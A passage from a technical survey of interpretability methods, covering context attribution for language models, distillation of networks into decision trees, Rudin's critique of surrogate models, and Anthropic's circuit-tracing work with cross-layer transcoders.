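$$\alpha\big[\log p(C \setminus r) - \log p(\varnothing)\big] + (1-\alpha)\big[\log p(C) - \log p(r)\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability of the original answer given the text in brackets. Lower is better. The first term is small if the answer becomes improbable without the part (necessity), and the second is small if the part alone is enough for the answer (sufficiency). With TreeFinder's setting of $\alpha = 0.25$, either statement about Illinois law scores 0.74, while an irrelevant sentence scores 2.91. Both statements would therefore survive.

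TreeFinder divides the document into about six chunks, keeps the best three, divides those further, and continues down to single sentences. The number of model calls grows logarithmically with the number of sentences, whereas MExGen's first round needs calls for every sentence.

Pirenne and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to compare TreeFinder with ContextCite, which fits a linear surrogate to randomly masked documents, and TracLLM, another tree search. On HotpotQA, TreeFinder took 5.7 seconds and 47 calls per question, ContextCite 5.8 seconds and 32 calls, and TracLLM 25.6 seconds and 293 calls. TreeFinder's extra calls take little time because many contain only a small part of the document.

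The accuracy results are mixed. On HotpotQA, TreeFinder was worse at choosing the top few sentences but better when choosing four or five. TracLLM did better on two of the other test sets, both with long documents. The test used the same kind of score that TreeFinder optimises, which should have favoured TreeFinder.

Testing for sufficiency can also mislead, because a model may fail to use a fact in a long document but use it when given the sentence alone. TreeFinder would then attribute the original answer to a sentence that played no part in it. Other sentences, such as "It also applies to subsidiaries", lose their meaning in isolation.

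### A smaller model picks the region

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) saves calls to a large model by using a smaller one for the first stage. It runs LIME on the smaller model to find the most important paragraphs, then the most important sentences within them. It then runs LIME on the large model to score the individual words in those sentences, leaving the rest of the document unmasked.

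They tested it on yes/no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. The large models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and the main smaller model was Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows the average drop in the probability of GPT-4o's answer when the top 1 to 100 words are deleted:

| Method | Contracts | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME on GPT-4o, 1,000 masked texts | 0 | 0 |
| LIME on the smaller model, 10,000 masked texts | 0 | 0 |
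| Focus-LIME | 0.481 | 0.287 |
| Focus-LIME without the smaller model | 0.489 | 0.291 |

The zeros are not very surprising, because one contract in the paper has 6,000 words and 1,000 masked texts are far too few to fit a separate score for each. Deleting 100 words chosen almost at random from such a contract would rarely change the answer, so any method that finds the right paragraph should easily beat plain LIME. A comparison with LIME on sentences would have been more informative. The last two rows are better evidence, because they show that using a smaller model to choose the region barely reduced faithfulness.

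The highlighted words also matched the evidence that lawyers had marked in the contracts. When Focus-LIME selected twice as many words as the lawyers had, it found 91% of the words they had marked.

The risk is that the two models rely on different passages. The comparison of Llama-2 models of different sizes found little overlap between their top-ranked words. Focus-LIME needs the models to agree only on the region, which is easier, especially when a single clause decides the answer. But if the smaller model discards a passage that the large model uses, Focus-LIME never masks or scores that passage, and the explanation doesn't show that it was left out.

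### Tracing answers through long reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. Most attribution methods explain one output token at a time, so explaining 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 attributions over the whole context. With integrated gradients, for example, this can take over ten hours (Pan, Liu et al., 2026, *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*).

High scores also tend to go to the wrong text. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the answer "42" depends most directly on that sentence, so the numbers in the original question get low scores. In one example from Pan and colleagues, the input's share of the attribution fell from 19% when the model answered directly to 7% when it reasoned first. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the input fell from 26% to 9%.

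Their method, FlashTrace, explains a whole stretch of output at once. In each attention layer, token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to token $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is a transformed version of token $j$'s vector. Since $v_j$ doesn't depend on the receiving token, the contribution to a stretch $S$ is

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}.$$

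If three output tokens give token $j$ weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the program adds them to get 0.6 and multiplies the long vector $v_j$ once instead of three times.

To turn the combined contribution $z$ into a score, FlashTrace compares it with $y$, the sum of the output tokens' vectors:

$$\max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\big).$$

$\|y\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $y$. For $y = (3, -1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, removing the contribution reduces this sum from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. Contributions to different output tokens can cancel when they are added, although Pan and colleagues did not find that this harmed their results.

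FlashTrace then traces the reasoning's credit back to the input. Suppose the first pass gives 10% of the credit to the input and 90% to the reasoning. A second pass explains the reasoning tokens, weighted by the credit they received. If it assigns 40% of that credit to the input, the input's total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46. Further passes could redistribute the rest, but the experiments used only one extra pass.

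For 5,000 output tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a machine with five Nvidia A800 chips. IFR, the fastest of the other methods tested at that length, took over 38 minutes. It uses the same kind of score but handles one output token at a time. FlashTrace's advantage was much smaller in Pan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, where it took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7 with a context of 4,096 tokens.

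The accuracy tests mostly used Qwen-3 8B. In one task, the model had to follow a value through a series of assignments, such as X1 = 7 and X2 = X1, scattered through irrelevant text. For chains of four assignments, FlashTrace ranked 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of the input, compared with 25% for IFR. For chains of ten, it ranked 51% of them in the top tenth, compared with 17% for the next-best method. These inputs had only 1,024 tokens, so they test long reasoning chains better than long documents.

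Gains on ordinary questions were smaller. The table shows the average probability of the model's original text as top-ranked input tokens are deleted, so lower values are better.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 0.354 | 0.146 |
| FlashTrace | 0.348 | 0.128 |

On the multi-step questions, the extra pass made almost no difference: FlashTrace scored 0.127 without it and 0.128 with it. A second measure, which also accounts for the size of the attribution scores, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. Pan and colleagues say that the extra pass significantly improves faithfulness, but these numbers don't support that. The pass may make little difference here because the test ranks only input tokens, so credit left on the reasoning does no harm unless it changes their order.

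Tracing back through intermediate text can matter more in conversations with many steps. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces the actions of AI agents back through a conversation one turn at a time. On TauBench, a set of such conversations, this raised the share of original source turns found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models. The same tracing also improved a simple text-retrieval method, from 40% to 77%, so much of the gain comes from working one turn at a time.

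FlashTrace needs the model's internal values, so it can't explain a commercial model that returns only text. It also does poorly when evidence is spread thinly over many tokens. In a later comparison on questions about images, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) finds that FlashTrace beat most older methods on two datasets but did worse on visual puzzles than attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers.

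### Which text counts as input

Each word a language model writes is output at first, then becomes input for the words that follow. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores therefore have no fixed meaning until the user specifies five things: the number to explain, the output it belongs to, what stays fixed, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit.

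Two explanations of the same output word can both be correct if they answer different questions. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An explanation of why "noir" came next can reasonably credit "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. An explanation of which English word "noir" came from should consider only the English sentence and credit "black".

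Nguyen measured the difference with integrated gradients on OLMoE, an open language model, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. When all text could receive attribution, 29% went to the model's own earlier words and 25% to the question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Holding the model's words fixed and excluding them from attribution also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared only about half of their top five tokens.

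A source document can contribute to a false statement in a summary even when such scores give most of the credit to the summary's preceding words. Concluding that the document played no part is an easy mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. The scores show what made the next token likely, but finding the passage that led to the false statement requires a separate attribution in which only the document can receive credit.

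The same distinction applies to MExGen's scalarizers. Log Prob measures how well the document supports the original wording, while BERTScore measures how the document changes what the model writes. If a summary mentions "Marie Curie", Log Prob keeps "Marie" in place when it scores "Curie", so "Curie" may remain probable even after every sentence about her has been masked. BERTScore compares the original summary with a newly written one, from which both words can disappear.

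## Distilling a network into a decision tree

Attribution explains one output at a time. To get one explanation that covers every input, researchers can train a readable surrogate, such as a decision tree, to imitate the whole network. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) distills a digit classifier with 99.21% accuracy into a tree with 96.76% accuracy. Pixels are poor inputs for a tree when the images are photographs, so later surrogates use image parts or named concepts. One of these agrees with its network on about 98% of ordinary test images, but when an edit to an image changes the network's answer, the surrogate's answer hardly ever changes.

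### Growing a tree by querying the network

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which grows such a tree from a trained network. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of examples near the bottom of the tree because every split divides the data. TREPAN generates more examples by drawing random inputs that would reach a given node and running the network on them, so that it bases each split on at least 1,000 inputs.

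TREPAN first expands the node where splitting could remove the most disagreement between the tree and the network. It measures this by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the node by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. For example, a node that 30% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it before a node that 5% of inputs reach, with 40% disagreement, which scores 0.02.

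The tests have the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold", which can greatly reduce the number of leaves a tree needs. For example, a single neuron can compute a majority vote among 21 yes/no features. A tree that tests one feature per node needs 705,432 leaves to represent that vote, while a tree with an 11-of-21 test needs two.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes and tested them on four datasets:

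| Dataset | Features | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Congressional votes | 15 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the labels by C4.5, a standard algorithm, though the difference was not significant on the promoter data. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes and C4.5's averaged 155.

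Craven and Shavlik wrote that TREPAN scales well to large networks and high-dimensional inputs, but their networks had at most 40 hidden units and at most 64 input features. They also acknowledged that some networks may require very large trees for high agreement. TREPAN also generates inputs by drawing each feature's value separately, which creates some odd combinations in patient data but would produce static instead of realistic images.

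### Filters at the nodes, fixed answers at the leaves

Each node $i$ of Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree has a filter $\mathbf{w}_i$ with one weight per pixel. The program multiplies the pixels by their weights, adds the results and a constant $b_i$, and converts the total into a probability of branching right:

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

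With $\beta = 1$, a total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. A larger $\beta$ pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Each leaf $\ell$ has a probability distribution over the classes, $Q^\ell$, which is the same for every image. The probability that an image $\mathbf{x}$ reaches leaf $\ell$, $P^\ell(\mathbf{x})$, is the product of the branching probabilities on the path from the root to that leaf.

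Since all the decisions are probabilities, gradient descent can adjust every filter and leaf at once, whereas ordinary algorithms choose one split at a time. Training minimises the mismatch (cross-entropy) between the target distribution $T$ and each leaf's distribution, weighted by the probability of reaching the leaf:

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x}) \sum_k T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k.$$

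This follows Frosst and Hinton's description in words. Their printed formula has an extra logarithm, which would apply to a negative number.

The targets mix the true labels with the network's output probabilities. Suppose an image shows a 3 whose ends almost close. The label is just "3", but the network might give 0.7 to "3" and 0.3 to "8", so the targets also show that the image resembles an 8.

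Suppose a tree with one node and two leaves is trained only to match the network's output. The left leaf assigns a probability of 0.90 to "3" and 0.10 to "8", and the right leaf assigns 0.05 and 0.95. The mismatch with the network's output is 0.76 for the left leaf and 2.11 for the right. If the image goes left with probability 0.6, the loss is 1.30. Raising that probability to 0.8 lowers the loss to 1.03, so training changes the node's filter to send similar images left more often.

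Without a further constraint, some nodes got stuck sending nearly every image the same way. The curve $\sigma$ is almost flat there, so the gradient is close to zero and training can't correct the node. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for uneven splits,

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \big[0.5\log \alpha_i + 0.5\log(1-\alpha_i)\big],$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the average probability of branching right among the images that reach node $i$. An even split costs $0.69\lambda$, and a split of 99 to 1 costs $2.31\lambda$. Lower in the tree an uneven split may be correct, for example at a node that receives many 3s and few 8s. Halving $\lambda$ at each level gave better accuracy.

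### What the tree gains and what a path shows

Frosst and Hinton also used Connect4, where the task is to predict a game's result from a board position, and Letter, which describes printed capital letters by numerical measurements.

| Dataset | Network | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Connect4 | not reported | 78.63% | 80.60% |
| Letter | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 78.0% | 81.0% |

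Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only a sixth of it on Letter. Even on MNIST, the distilled tree makes four times as many errors as the network. Frosst and Hinton don't report how often the distilled tree and the network agree, but their accuracies imply that they agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of MNIST examples and between 76.9% and 85.1% of Letter examples.

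The tree takes its answer from the most probable leaf, so the explanation is the filters on the path to that leaf and the direction taken at each. The MNIST tree has eight levels, so each explanation has eight filters, which a reader can view as pictures. In a smaller, four-level tree, one node has only 3 and 8 left as likely answers, and its filter responds to the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. The first filter for Connect4 separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but the explanation then involves all 255 filters.

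These filters describe the tree. Frosst and Hinton say the tree imitates the network's outputs but works in a completely different way, and they propose using it in place of the network.

### Larger inputs and deeper trees

A filter with one weight per pixel works on MNIST because the digits are centred and similar in size. A dog can appear anywhere in a photograph and at any size, so no single template fits it. In a review, the word "bad" is similarly hard to interpret without further tests for whether "not" comes just before it, and a tree has to repeat those tests on every branch where they matter.

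The number of leaves doubles with each level. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs at least ten levels to have one leaf per class, and a tree with 20 levels has over a million leaves. Deeper trees also leave less training data for each leaf. MNIST's 60,000 training images give each of 256 leaves about 234 images on average, but a tree with 16 levels would have less than one per leaf. Frosst and Hinton point out that the network can label any number of additional images, which helps with the shortage of data, but a tree with a million leaves would still be too large for a person to read.

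Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* that a single explanation simple enough to understand is unlikely to be faithful for all inputs. They train the network so that a separate small tree can imitate it for each of several familiar groups, such as patients who have had surgery and patients who haven't. This requires control over training, so it can't explain a network that has already been trained.

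A larger surrogate isn't necessarily more faithful. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distilled a neural network that chooses switching actions for a power grid. A single tree with 100 leaves chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test situations, and top-three agreement was 99.9%. A forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total matched the network only 63.3% of the time. Even the single tree is 18 levels deep, so an explanation can involve up to 18 tests.

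### Formulas in the leaves

A tree needs fewer leaves if each leaf contains a formula instead of a fixed answer. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compared four algorithms that put a linear formula without interactions in every leaf. Ideally, the splits account for all the interactions.

One of their tests used the function

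$$f(\mathbf{x}) = x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3,$$

with every feature between −1 and 1. A single linear formula explains 85% of the variation, because it misses the interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$. Splitting at $x_3 = 0$ allows a different slope for $x_2$ on each side, which raises the share to 96%. Each further doubling of the leaves cuts the unexplained part to about a quarter. In the experiment, trees that imitated a linear model with this interaction had an $R^2$ of 0.963 with about two leaves and 0.999 with about 16.

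Sixteen leaves are a lot for such a simple function. Smooth interactions need many splits because a tree can only approximate them in steps, while abrupt ones can need very few. In another test, the slope of $x_2$ jumped depending on two other features, and four leaves captured the function. The algorithms SLIM and GUIDE found those four regions, but the other two, MOB and CTree, tended to split on $x_2$ itself, so they produced more leaves and a worse fit.

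The number of leaves can also vary with the training sample. At one setting, SLIM produced between 8 and 17 leaves when it imitated a boosted-tree model of the first function. Herbinger and colleagues conclude that readability declines very quickly as the number of regions grows. They used simulated data with only three or four features in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about images or text.

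An additive surrogate can also test an existing explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, average each feature's SHAP values over inputs where that feature has a similar value, add up the averages, and check how well the total reproduces the model's output on new data. They also add up partial dependence curves, which give the model's average output when one feature is set to each value in turn. Partial dependence did slightly better where the features were independent, and SHAP did better on real data with dependent features. The method fits only a constant, so a good score reflects the explanation rather than the surrogate's flexibility.

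### Splitting on image parts and named concepts

Better splitting variables help more than better leaves when the input is an image. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits a tree near one image and splits on whether each super-pixel is visible. In one example, a classifier gives "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83%. LIME assigns scores of 0.4 and 0.3 to the two most important of the 11 segments, which suggests that both matter a lot. But the probability is already 77% with only the first segment visible, and adding the second raises it to only 81%. A tree can show that the second segment hardly matters once the first is visible. Under certain conditions it can also match the classifier perfectly, but only for masked versions of that one image.

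A surrogate for the whole model needs variables that have the same meaning in every image. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews methods that look for human-named concepts, such as "eye" or "striped", inside a network. These methods typically train a simple model on labelled examples to predict whether a concept is present from the network's activations. A surrogate can then use the concepts as its inputs. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes one such method, ELUDE, which distils a model's predictions into a linear classifier on concept labels.

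The concept labels are often imperfect, particularly if another model supplies them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that inaccurate labels do no harm as long as their errors are not systematically correlated with the features the network has learned. If a labelling model wrongly reports "snow" in many photographs of wolves, for example, the surrogate's "snow" score will partly measure wolves, and a reader of the explanation would have no way of knowing this.

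*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains a ViT-Base classifier one class at a time, without concept labels. It finds recurring image parts by grouping small image areas that the network represents similarly, and people then name the groups by looking at them. A flexible surrogate model first learns which groups matter. *AtomEx* then replaces the surrogate with a scorecard, on which a group earns a whole number of points if it covers enough of the image.

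The school-bus card has six groups, including window rows, yellow panels and wheels, and requires 5 points. One bus scores 14, but an ambulance scores only 2, for its wheels, and falls short.

On 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the cards had a balanced fidelity of 98.4%, which averages their rates of agreement with the network on images it assigns to the class and images it doesn't. Nearly all the cards used four to six groups. But most of the images the network didn't assign to the class were easy to reject because they looked nothing like it. When these images came from the five most similar classes, the cards rejected only 62% of them, which would put balanced fidelity at about 80%. For beagles, the rejection rate was only 16%, rising to 31% with a version that also subtracts points for evidence against the class.

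Thirty people studied the cards for three classes and then predicted the classifier's yes-or-no answers for 24 new photographs. They were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Where a card disagreed with the classifier, they were right only 30% of the time because they followed the card. Even a short rule is evidently hard to apply when the reader has to recognise the parts and judge their areas by eye.

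### Rudin's objection

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that surrogates should not be used for important decisions. A surrogate that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, so a user can't trust the explanation or, by extension, the model. A surrogate that agreed perfectly would make the original model unnecessary.

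Anyone with access to both the surrogate and the original model can run them on the same input and discard the explanation if their answers differ. It is harder to tell when they give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

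*AtomEx* measures this difference. Tredowicz and colleagues replaced the pixels of one group at a time with pixels from another image. When this changed the network's decision, it also changed the flexible surrogate's decision in only 2% to 4% of cases, and the scorecards did little better. One reason is that the scorecards can give a class more points than it needs. The bus with 14 points needs only 5, and it would keep at least 9 after losing any one group. Tredowicz and colleagues say they have not recovered the network's causal mechanism. Surrogates for a network's internal parts are meant to get closer to that mechanism.

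One reply to Rudin is that an auditor often has to examine a fixed model and can't replace it. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) extracts trees from BERT-based language models to find which occupations the models associate with which gender. The trees imitate only this part of the models' behaviour, because a tree for a whole language model could be infeasible to compute.

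Their method also gives a statistical guarantee of agreement. In the simplest case, where a tree matches the model on every one of $m$ sampled inputs, the standard result is that the true disagreement is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

$|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of trees the algorithm could have produced. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, 475 inputs are enough for a billion possible trees, and about 4,700 are enough for $10^{100}$. Ozaki and colleagues extend the result to trees that make a few errors on the sample. The size of the language model doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee requires no more samples for a large model than for a small one. But a large model's behaviour may be too complicated for any small tree to match on the sample.

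The guarantee covers only outputs, and only for inputs like those in the sample. ProPublica's analysis was an audit too, so Rudin's objection about reasons also applies to audits. An auditor who can query the model can partly address this by generating inputs in which race, age and criminal history vary independently. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which is an advantage here, although it produces some unnatural inputs.

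Proving that a surrogate and a model always agree is much harder than estimating how often they do. Vidal and Ferry report that deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to an ensemble of trees is NP-hard. The check is no easier for a neural network. Even for a tree with only one leaf, it requires proving that the network assigns every input the same class, which is the problem that makes exact verifiers slow. Some methods avoid the check by compiling an ensemble into the smallest single tree that behaves identically. That tree could replace the ensemble but may be too large to read. Rudin's remark that a perfectly faithful surrogate would make the original interpretable therefore holds only for surrogates small enough to read.

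The other reply is to deploy the surrogate itself, as Frosst and Hinton propose. Its explanations are then accurate by definition, and the network is used only to train it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much predictive accuracy is lost. For tabular data the loss is often small, which supports Rudin's advice to use a readable model from the start. Rudin reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

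Distillation loses more accuracy on images. Replacing the MNIST network with its tree raises the error rate from 0.79% to 3.24%, and the *AtomEx* cards accept more than a third of the look-alikes that the network rejects.

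## Replacing the inside of a language model with readable parts

A surrogate for a whole network can give the right answer for the wrong reason, but this is less likely if it has to imitate each layer separately. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained readable substitutes for the feed-forward layers of two language models at the AI company Anthropic. With these substitutes, the smaller model still gave its original top answer on 50% of test prompts. For any single prompt, correction terms make the match exact, and a program can then draw a graph of the steps from the prompt to the answer. A person needs hours to read one graph. By late 2026, other researchers, including some at Anthropic, were arguing that the original neurons are readable without substitutes.

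### Neurons and superposition

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers add information from other tokens to it, while feed-forward layers, or MLPs, process each token on its own. An MLP has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the stream, called its activation, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream.

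Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret even though they look like the natural parts to study. In a well-known example, a neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons uses a combination of neurons for each concept, so each neuron helps represent several concepts.

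For example, four neurons can represent four concepts if each concept has its own neuron. If each concept has a pair of neurons instead, they can represent six, because four neurons form six pairs. Each neuron then belongs to three pairs, so it fires for three unrelated concepts. Suppose "cat" uses neurons 1 and 2 and "car" uses neurons 3 and 4. When both are active, all four neurons fire and all six concepts seem to be present. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

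### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo this mixing. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. In the example, the list would have six entries, one per pair. Researchers call the entries features or latents ("latents" avoids confusion with features of the input) and the whole set a dictionary.

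A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains, but not how the layer computes it. A transcoder instead takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from the stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

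Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ contains the latents' activations, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the MLP's true output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights $W$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}-\mathbf{y}^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|\mathbf{w}_i^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

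The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises active latents. Here $\mathbf{w}_i^{\ell}$ is all the output weights of latent $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. Since $\tanh$ levels off at 1, the penalty approximates the number of active latents, so training favours a few strong latents over many weak ones. For example, if $c\,\|\mathbf{w}\|$ is 1, a single latent with an activation of 3 adds 0.995 to the sum, while three latents with an activation of 1 add 2.28 in total.

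The two models were 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

| Largest dictionary | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training text | about 3 billion tokens | about 16 billion tokens |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's reconstruction error was nearly twice as large, although its dictionary had three times as many latents.

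The 50% agreement is for 18L with all its MLPs replaced, so errors in early layers affect later ones. The test used only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with a probability below 80%, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Extrapolating from scaling curves, Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that putting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions about as poor as those of a model with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the training compute. That estimate predates cross-layer transcoders.

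Building a dictionary also takes more computing time as models grow. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a dictionary of 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and one of 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Like a learned explainer, a dictionary can then be reused for any number of prompts.

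Letting latents write to several layers shortens the explanations. For one analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. But the shorter path can hide steps that the original model takes. With separate transcoders, latents for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" appeared to reinforce one another over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this.

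### Making the copy exact on one prompt

A copy that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction at every token, and add it to the prediction as a constant. If the MLP outputs 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.4, this error term is 0.6. They also hold attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then reproduces the original's output exactly.

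This exactness comes partly from how the error terms are defined, because they would make up the difference even if the dictionary were useless. The error terms are also constants, so if a researcher switches off a latent, the 0.6 stays in place, although the original might have behaved differently.

The correction does make attribution simple. With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each latent is a plain sum, in which an earlier latent $s$ contributes

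$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

to a later latent $t$. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ covers all direct routes between them. A latent with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Integrated gradients and Shapley values would give the same 1.5 from a baseline of zero, so the disagreements between attribution methods don't arise at this step. The program needs no masked inputs, only one backward pass for each latent it explains.

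The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely outputs, and its edges are the contributions. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them.

### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

One graph shows how 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The researchers grouped three latents that respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the word's first letter matters here. These latents activate others that promote answers with D as the first letter. "Analytics" does the same for A as the second letter, and "Group" for G as the third. Later latents combine the letters, first into "DA" and then into "DAG". Latents that detect an unfinished acronym also promote the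 answer.

A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by reversing the sign of chosen activations in 18L. Reversing the latents for a word weakened the latents for its initial, and reversing those for "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the ones for "DA". As they point out, the arithmetic nearly guarantees an effect on the next latent in a path, so the evidence comes from effects further along. Some of these later effects were weak. Reversing the latent for "A" in second place barely changed the answer until they made the intervention five times stronger.

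A graph of how Haiku computes 36 + 59 shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. To test this, the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place and kept the tens digit unchanged. But suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

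Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. One layer after a disturbance, the copy and the original changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

Anthropic released an open-source library for the method. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work, with commentary by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

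### Where the graphs fail

Holding the attention patterns fixed can remove the most important step from the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option's label but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

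In other cases, error terms dominate the graph. The model refused one prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Dictionaries do badly on text unlike their training data, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use such text.

The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity determines the answer. Haiku has latents that promote "can't answer" responses, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model invents a fact, a researcher has to know which of its tens of millions of latents failed to activate.

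The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even the successful accounts are simplified, because they leave out the error terms and many of the latents.

### Reading time and labels

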